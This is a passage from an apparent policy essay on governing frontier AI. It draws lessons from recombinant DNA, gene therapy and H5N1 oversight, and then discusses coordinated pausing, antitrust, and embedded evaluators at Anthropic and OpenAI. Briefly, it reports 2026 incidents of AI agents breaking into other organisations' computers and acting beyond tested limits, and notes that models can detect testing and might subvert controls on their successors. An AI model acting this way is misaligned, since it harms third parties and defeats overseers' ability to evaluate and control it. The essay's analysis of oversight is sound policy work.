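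The case for review before release is unusually strong for open models at the frontier, though, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The NIH made the same point in 1976 when it noted that ending the experiments would not stop escaped organisms from spreading. Delay or refusal would also do the most harm here, because researchers and small companies that can't afford to train such a model would lose their chance to examine and build on it. An advisory body that published its concerns and left the decision to the developer would do little harm to openness, but the copies still could not be recalled if the developer was wrong to release the model.

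### Rules written before the risks are clear

Watson's complaint about unmeasured risk now comes up in arguments about AI. Huang told an interviewer that predictions of human extinction were irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as “doomsday narratives”* (2026). Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after saying that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That is a much stronger claim than Watson's view that the risk is unknown, which is a reason to gather evidence before making rules. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, because a slowdown would leave his company with unsold chips.

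Ball has better evidence that early rules can miss their target. Many of the thresholds governments proposed were based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then began building reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball says many of the thresholds would not have covered these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He expects more changes of this kind and doubts that traditional regulators can keep up.

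A body that can revise its own rules is less vulnerable to this problem than a statute. The NIH made that argument in 1976, when it listed slowness and inflexibility among the drawbacks of federal legislation, but two and a half years passed before its own first revision took effect. If a body had the power to approve models, a wrong early rule could hold up harmless work or let dangerous work through until someone changed it. A body that only collects evidence and publishes advice does much less harm when it is wrong, and its work is one way to find out what the rules should be.

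Huang's position leaves some room for such a body. He wants AI to develop as fast as possible but says companies should not release unsafe products, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Two weeks after his speech at Dreamforce, he signed the White House Accord, which promises regular meetings on common safety standards. Since the accord has no penalties, he could sign it and still oppose new laws.

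## What would make competing companies comply?

The White House Accord has no penalties, so it will work only if each company would rather keep its promises than gain on its rivals by breaking them. The NIH had an easier task in 1976 because it paid for most of the research it wanted to control.

### The power to withhold money

Fredrickson writes that the NIH supported "most but by no means all" of the affected research. Few university biologists could run a laboratory without grants, so the threat of losing NIH money was serious, and the NIH sometimes did withdraw it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at UCLA, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH later took away some of his funding.

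Even scientists who depended on grants sometimes broke the rules to get a result first. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other laboratories to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again with a certified plasmid.

AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no agency can control them by threatening to withdraw grants. They more closely resemble the biotechnology companies of the 1970s, which could also do without federal money.

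### The failed bills of 1977

In June 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* noted that private companies could do recombinant DNA experiments "with no imposed restrictions or safeguards". The government had already tried to change this. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies told Joseph Califano, the health secretary, that only a new law could extend the NIH Guidelines to all research in the country. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill that April, then rewrote it to create the licensing commission that alarmed many scientists. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* described a milder House bill that would have applied the Guidelines' safety requirements to public and private work for two years. *Time* expected Congress to restrain everyone, including companies.

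Johnson records that Kennedy's bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both passed full committee but never reached the floor. Scientists had lobbied hard against them. In February 1977 the NIH had invited their leaders to Bethesda to hear passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson thought any indifference they still had disappeared soon afterwards. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Another reason, according to Xconomy, was that the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other.

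In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much weaker bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on it either. By then biologists had much better evidence that the work was safe, so legislators had less reason to act. Supporters of an AI law may face the opposite problem, since the evidence of danger has grown while the companies have become far richer than the biotechnology firms ever were.

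States and cities filled part of the gap. Cambridge's ordinance covered companies as well as universities, and several other places passed their own rules. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after biologists lobbied him, calling it a restriction of academic freedom. Fredrickson considered the "Balkanization" of regulation one of the most serious threats of the period. Differing local laws gave companies a reason to accept a single national standard, even a voluntary one.

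### Voluntary compliance and trade secrets

Companies feared that complying would mean giving away their inventions. In *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (May 1977), Whale warned that early disclosure would leave a company almost no chance of a patent. Whale did not think the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets gave enough protection. Fredrickson conceded after the 1978 revision that the NIH still had only limited ability to protect company data sent to the RAC.

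In January 1980, the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines. A company could set up a biosafety committee and submit its projects much as a university did. Before submitting a document, the company could ask whether the NIH would be able to keep it confidential. The edition in the Federal Register (1994) still included voluntary compliance. Secrecy was still in dispute more than twenty years after the first Guidelines, when BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, complained that a new NIH proposal would unlawfully disclose trade secrets.

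The government also tried rewards. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes a plan to process patent applications up to six months faster if applicants doing recombinant DNA research certified that they followed the Guidelines. They could leave out any requirement that would make them lose their patent rights.

Regulators could offer a stronger incentive, because a company would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell any drug it made. Califano asked the FDA and other agencies to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research, and in December 1978 the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations.

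How well the companies complied is uncertain. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but gave no figures, and Baltimore was speaking from memory when he said that everyone followed the RAC. Compliance also became less burdensome over time. By July 1981, before the first drug made with recombinant DNA went on sale, the NIH had exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12. Even if the companies did comply, their record is therefore weak evidence that a business will obey a voluntary rule that costs it billions of dollars.

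### He Jiankui and the limits of professional norms

Gene editing tested a professional norm that neither funding nor law backed in every laboratory. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that the organisers of the 2018 gene-editing summit invited He Jiankui to speak without knowing that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. His edits altered CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

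The Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the 2015 summit whose statement called such work irresponsible, so the rule was not simply a foreign one. The organisers of the 2018 summit could condemn He only after the girls had been born. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge admit that scientists cannot monitor such work globally, so another experiment like He's could remain secret if the researcher did not want attention.

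A norm can fail even when almost everyone accepts it. If 1,000 laboratories can do a forbidden experiment and each has a 99.9% chance of obeying the norm, the chance that all of them obey is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Frontier AI has far fewer developers, which makes each one easier to watch. But if five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. Companies also have more to gain from cheating than He Jiankui did, and the others may stop complying once they suspect that one has cheated.

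### Two companies and a year's slowdown

A hypothetical example shows why a company might break such a promise. Companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for a year. The table shows what that year is worth to each company in billions of dollars, after accounting for the risk of an accident, with A's value first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
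| **A continues** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B slows down, A makes 14 by continuing and 10 by slowing down. If B continues, A makes 5 by continuing and 2 by slowing down. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B, facing the same payoffs, continues too. They make 5 each, although they would have made 10 each if both had slowed down.

A law that punishes any company that continues would make slowing down A's better choice, whatever B does, if the expected penalty exceeded $4 billion, the most A can gain by continuing. The fine must be more than $8 billion if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than $40 billion if they catch one in ten. The EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly revenue of $30 billion is $0.9 billion, which would be too small here even if the regulator caught every violation.

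Inspection can help without a fine if it is quick. Suppose both companies promise to slow down, A cheats, inspectors expose it after three months, and B immediately returns to full speed. A earns three months at the yearly rate of 14 and nine months at the rate of 5, for a total of 7.25, which is less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping its promise. If the inspectors take eight months, A earns 11, which is more than it would have earned by keeping its promise. B loses little from trusting A when the inspectors are quick, since it ends the year with 4.25 instead of the 5 it would have earned by racing from the start.

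When inspections are quick, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe. With these numbers, a company should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the other will too. But this assumes that B can recover from a three-month disadvantage. If A uses those three months to build a model that speeds up all its later research, B may never catch up.

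Control of chips or markets, by contrast, can hurt a company before anyone proves a violation. Suppose chip makers may sell only to companies that have slowed down and let inspectors confirm it, and going without new chips lowers a company's payoff by 5 over the year. Slowing down is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it is worth 10 rather than 9 if the rival slows down and 2 rather than 0 if the rival continues. A government could get the same result by closing a large enough market to companies that refuse these terms.

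Withholding chips from companies that don't comply is the closest equivalent to the NIH withholding grants, because companies need chips as biologists needed money. But a company keeps the chips it already has, and chip makers lose sales when they refuse a customer. Nvidia would probably refuse one only under a legal order.

The numbers also depend on what executives believe. If they thought racing seriously risked destroying their own company, continuing might be worth less than 10 even while the rival waited. Better evidence of danger could then partly replace a penalty.

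### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested how companies could stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
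4. The developer, perhaps with an auditor, finds out what went wrong and puts precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would stop training and releasing similar models, and would stop publishing related research. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which they could not do if they had released the weights. Alaga and Schuett therefore think companies in the scheme should not make frontier models open-weight.

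They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the companies.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The other developers, with penalties under the contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
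| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising because it is better for the public than a purely voluntary scheme and more likely to happen than a new law. An auditor who tests every company's models can apply the same standard to all of them and pass on a warning without revealing one company's secrets to another. They warn that with several auditors, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

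Such a contract is weakest when a company refuses to stop. Alaga and Schuett note that courts in many countries can rarely force a company to carry one out, so the company could pay the penalty and continue. In the example above, a $3 billion penalty, even if it were certain to be imposed, would not stop a company that expected to gain $4 billion.

They also do not define how dangerous a model must be to start a pause, or which other models count as similar. Those definitions would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. If the incident had counted as a failed test, OpenAI's rivals would also have had to stop work on any similar models, and they might well have argued that theirs were different.

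### Antitrust law

Even companies that want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rivals to slow down resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output, because customers lose when products improve more slowly, much as they do when prices rise.

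On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over the slowdown the companies' leaders had discussed that month. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement and triple damages. They rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

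Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

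Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs would accept a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves as a substitute for each company being accountable for its own conduct.

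The companies can argue that they discussed safety standards and never agreed on a pace of development. Courts are much harsher towards a bare agreement to limit output than towards other cooperation between rivals, which they usually judge by the "rule of reason". This rule weighs the cooperation's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, so safety benefits are hard to count. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was against the public interest.

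The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents experts' views on whether an AI slowdown needs special treatment under antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. But many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. That would reassure companies about the government, but private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue. In the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also sees more room for safety cooperation under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

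The companies appear to want more than the narrow waiver Amodei described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in negotiations earlier in the year.

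The exemption has opponents on both the right and the left. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

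A shared auditor might reduce the antitrust risk, because each company would sign its own contract with the auditor and none with a competitor. Alaga and Schuett suspect this would help, but say they are not antitrust experts. Courts have sometimes found a conspiracy behind separate contracts with the same middleman, so the companies would still be at risk if they had agreed on the result beforehand. A law that set the pace would largely avoid this risk, because companies would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with one another.

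### What companies did alone in 2026

Some companies have slowed parts of their work without waiting for others. Altman said the July break-ins forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training too (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The six-week delay applies to pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text before developers refine it. Other research continues.

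The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it suspects the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

In the same model, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones does better. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

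The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, assumptions Lifland calls generous. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. Simple arithmetic still supports the general point. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the decisive level, so six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, even if nothing useful happens during them. He compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

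Anthropic has slowed down while its rivals are free to continue, but this may not contradict the payoff table, because a measure that changes the date of dangerous AI by a few days probably reduces the company's lead very little. The delay shows that Anthropic will accept a small sacrifice alone, but not what it would do if it might lose first place.

Amodei thinks good examples can spread without penalties. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Competition for staff could plausibly spread a practice such as hosting outside evaluators, which is a relatively small burden on a company. It is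 less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that falls far behind may lose the staff it hoped to attract.

### The United States and China

A rule that binds all American companies still leaves out their Chinese competitors. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while the Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so it is gone after a year. The lead might last longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have fewer advances to copy.

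Amodei and Lifland disagree about what this implies. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could last. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

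Any such agreement would need a way to catch cheats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that when Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June 2026, it wanted laboratories to be able to confirm that rivals abroad had stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret". A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules.

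The two governments have not gone nearly that far. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline in connection with a state visit. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is training models.

Access to the best American chips could give China a reason to slow down, but not if the United States withholds them whatever China does. A conditional offer might work better, although American officials would worry that China could take the chips, learn from them and then break the agreement.

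### What would settle the question

Companies obey a government that can stop them from selling, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June 2026. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down. The dispute is over whether anything weaker than a legal order would be enough.

The best evidence of whether companies will comply voluntarily would come from a case in which complying loses them business. Suppose an embedded evaluator tells a company that its most advanced model is unsafe, the company stops work on it for six months, and a competitor takes its customers. If several companies accepted such losses without a legal order, voluntary promises would deserve much more confidence. Lawmakers would have strong grounds for penalties if a company instead hid the finding or replaced the evaluator.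 The accord's audits could lead to such a case in 2027, but outsiders would learn of it only if someone published the result.

Researchers could also measure whether a short lead lasts. If competitors match each new frontier model within a few weeks, a company that stops briefly can recover, and quick inspection may be enough. If the leader pulls further ahead each time, even a small violation could be decisive, and a regulator would need to prevent it rather than punish it. A ruling in *Buist* would help show what companies may agree to without a new law. For China, the test is whether either government would let the other check how its largest data centres are being used.

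## Can reviewers judge the risk in time?

A law that every AI company obeyed would do little good if the people applying it misjudged the danger, or understood a model only after it was in wide use. The recombinant DNA reviewers had an advantage because they could keep the work under strict containment while they ran tests, and because *E. coli* K-12 changed little from year to year. The people who later reviewed gene therapy and influenza research had less time or worse information. AI reviewers have to judge models that companies replace every few months.

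### How the recombinant DNA reviewers learned

One fear at Asilomar was that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus might infect people with it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested this under conditions that favoured infection. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very readily, can cause tumours in newborn rodents and is not known to infect people. Their team joined the virus's complete DNA to a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli* K-12. They fed the bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal even a mild infection.

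None of the mice caught polyoma from the living bacteria. The purified recombinant DNA did not infect them either. Cloning had not damaged the viral DNA, because it did infect mice once the team cut it back out of the plasmid. In a second set of tests, the team replaced the plasmid with a virus that infects bacteria. When this virus carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, injecting it infected some mice, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. The two sets of results, which the team published in *Science* in March 1979, suggested that cloning polyoma's DNA in bacteria was safer than handling the virus itself, as many laboratories already did.

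Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. Tests on mice could show whether a known virus would escape from the bacteria in functional form, but not what would happen if bacteria in someone's gut made a hormone or a toxin, or whether an unidentified gene from a shotgun experiment might do harm.

A result of zero also doesn't rule out risk. If nothing happens in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 60 mice in a test stay healthy, for instance, up to 5% of such mice might still be vulnerable. The team made its test more demanding by giving each mouse far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would be likely to swallow.

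The answer came four years after Asilomar, partly because of the precautions. The team had to run the risk experiment in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former germ warfare research centre in Maryland, and opponents went to court in 1977 to block it. The relaxed Guidelines took effect two months before the papers appeared, so the NIH had acted largely on what infection specialists already knew about K-12.

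Biologists also learned from trying to weaken the bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, removed one strain's ability to make an ingredient of its cell wall, so that it should burst outside the laboratory. Some cells survived by making a slimy coat of sugars, and Curtiss had to remove that ability too. People at Asilomar had hoped for a safe strain within weeks, but the NIH did not certify this one until December 1976. Curtiss had been among the more worried scientists, but the work changed his mind. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he no longer thought recombinant DNA work with K-12 was dangerous.

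### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy was harder to judge because the only way to learn how patients would react was to treat them. The RAC reviewed the first trials in public. It published a list of questions for researchers in 1985, and the first approved treatment began in September 1990, in a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency.

In December 1995, the RAC considered a University of Pennsylvania trial for a disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. The researchers planned to use an adenovirus, a relative of some cold viruses, to carry a working gene into the liver. The volunteers would be adults whose illness was under control and who could not expect to benefit. Some members thought the trial was too risky for these volunteers and worried about sending the virus straight to the liver. The researchers agreed to put it into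 a vein elsewhere, and the RAC approved the trial. The FDA later had the researchers return to the original route, and nobody told the RAC.

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, received the highest dose on 13 September 1999 and died four days later after a massive immune reaction. The FDA found that he should not have received the infusion that day because his ammonia level was too high. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage, which the researchers should have reported at once and which should have halted the trial. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar virus, although the version the RAC saw had mentioned them.

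The committee had rightly worried about the treatment four years before the patient died. It could not have predicted how one patient would respond to one dose, but the earlier volunteers' liver damage was a warning, and the RAC could not act on it. Other teams had similar lapses. After the death, the NIH asked researchers using adenoviruses to report everything that had gone wrong. They listed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 to the NIH promptly, as the rules required. They had reported many of the others to the FDA, which kept such reports confidential.

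The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the RAC's role in 2013. By then researchers had run many hundreds of trials, and other bodies could judge most of them. The institute recommended that the RAC review individual trials only in exceptional cases where the usual reviewers could not adequately assess the risk, such as the first human use of a new way to deliver genes. The NIH adopted much of this advice in 2016, three years before it ended the reviews. The RAC's work had been most useful while the technique was new, when researchers planning trials could learn from public discussion of earlier ones.

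### The H5N1 papers

Biosecurity reviewers first saw two influenza experiments in 2011, after the scientists had finished them. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose response to flu is most like ours.

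The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, read the two manuscripts that autumn. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers back. The government then struggled to find a way to send the missing details to the scientists and health officials with good reason to see them.

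On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Since December, the members had heard Fouchier explain that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, and specialists argue that knowing the mutations would help countries watch for them in birds. The government had also just issued a policy on earlier review of such research. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that the meeting had been arranged to produce that result.

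It is hard to say which advice was right, since no one is known to have misused the papers and it is unclear how much they helped surveillance. The episode does show that a lot can depend on evidence reviewers have not yet seen, and that few choices remain once an experiment is over. The viruses already existed when the board reviewed the papers in 2011, so it could only argue about publication.

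### What AI reviewers can measure

Before training starts, reviewers can know how much computing power a company will use, what data it will train on, and what the previous model could do. They can also forecast the new model's general performance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted how well the finished model would guess the next piece of text, using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But reviewers cannot tell from such a forecast whether the model will be able to design a virus or deceive its users.

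After training, evaluators can test for such abilities directly. They set the model hacking tasks in simulated networks, ask biologists to judge its advice, or try to provoke it into lying. They can also read the reasoning it writes while it works, if the company lets them. The methods are still immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. More than a year later, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) still reported many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

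A result of zero is no more conclusive in tests of a model than it was in the experiments on mice. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour can be confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. If people then use the model 10 million times, that rate still allows up to 30,000 cases. Trying hard to provoke misbehaviour is the closest equivalent to giving the mice a higher dose. Unlike the mice, however, recent AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

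In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, gives this as one of three reasons why a test of the finished model may miss the danger. Another is that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a misaligned model could interfere with its successor before any outsider sees it. The third is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model that is safe in a company whose monitors cover every use may be dangerous in one where they don't.

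The incidents of 2026 support Apollo's argument. From July, AI companies disclosed repeated cases of models acting outside the limits of their tests, and some of the models reached other organisations' computers. Apollo notes that a test of the final version would have come too late for the best-known case, OpenAI's break-ins. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the chair of its science committee asked the British government what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

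### Review time and the interval between models

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has published enough reviews to show how long the work takes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for four weeks. METR published the results in May, about nine weeks after that period ended. In the same month, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The review was useful because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it covered a model from the winter.

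The delay was longer that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but it appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of dangerous acceleration.

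On the same day, METR published an estimate of that acceleration, which makes the delay look worse. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

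If the central estimate is right, the models improved as much in those 113 days as they used to in more than seven months.

Publication dates overstate the problem a little, because evaluators who work inside a company can warn it before they publish. They may also catch things that nobody outside could. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly increased research speed, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

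### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten the delay by observing a model while it is being developed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

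OpenAI followed a month later with more limited pilots, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and duration | What they examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Models, safety practices and risk management | No veto; redactions in set categories |
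| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay; Apollo may explain the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

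Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its right to explain those limits is essential, and Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect such actions.

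In September, Sam Altman pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the pledge, but praised its choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced it to invite them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much narrower job than METR's at Anthropic, though six weeks may be long enough to check one set of tests.

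Greater access has also made the evidence harder to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted anything they wrote but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

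Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up its competitors. If so, the secrecy has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, but outsiders then have to take METR's word. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons asked to see the full report. Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, White (2026) refused, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, and observed that commercial secrecy need not prevent private disclosure to Parliament. The request raises the problem of how to show dangerous details only to the people who need them, which the US government failed to solve in 2012.

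The evaluators' resources are another weakness. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The equivalent of two and a half people is not many to follow a company whose models now do much of the research. Anthropic also plans to use Accenture, a large consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That could supply the staff, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not exist yet.

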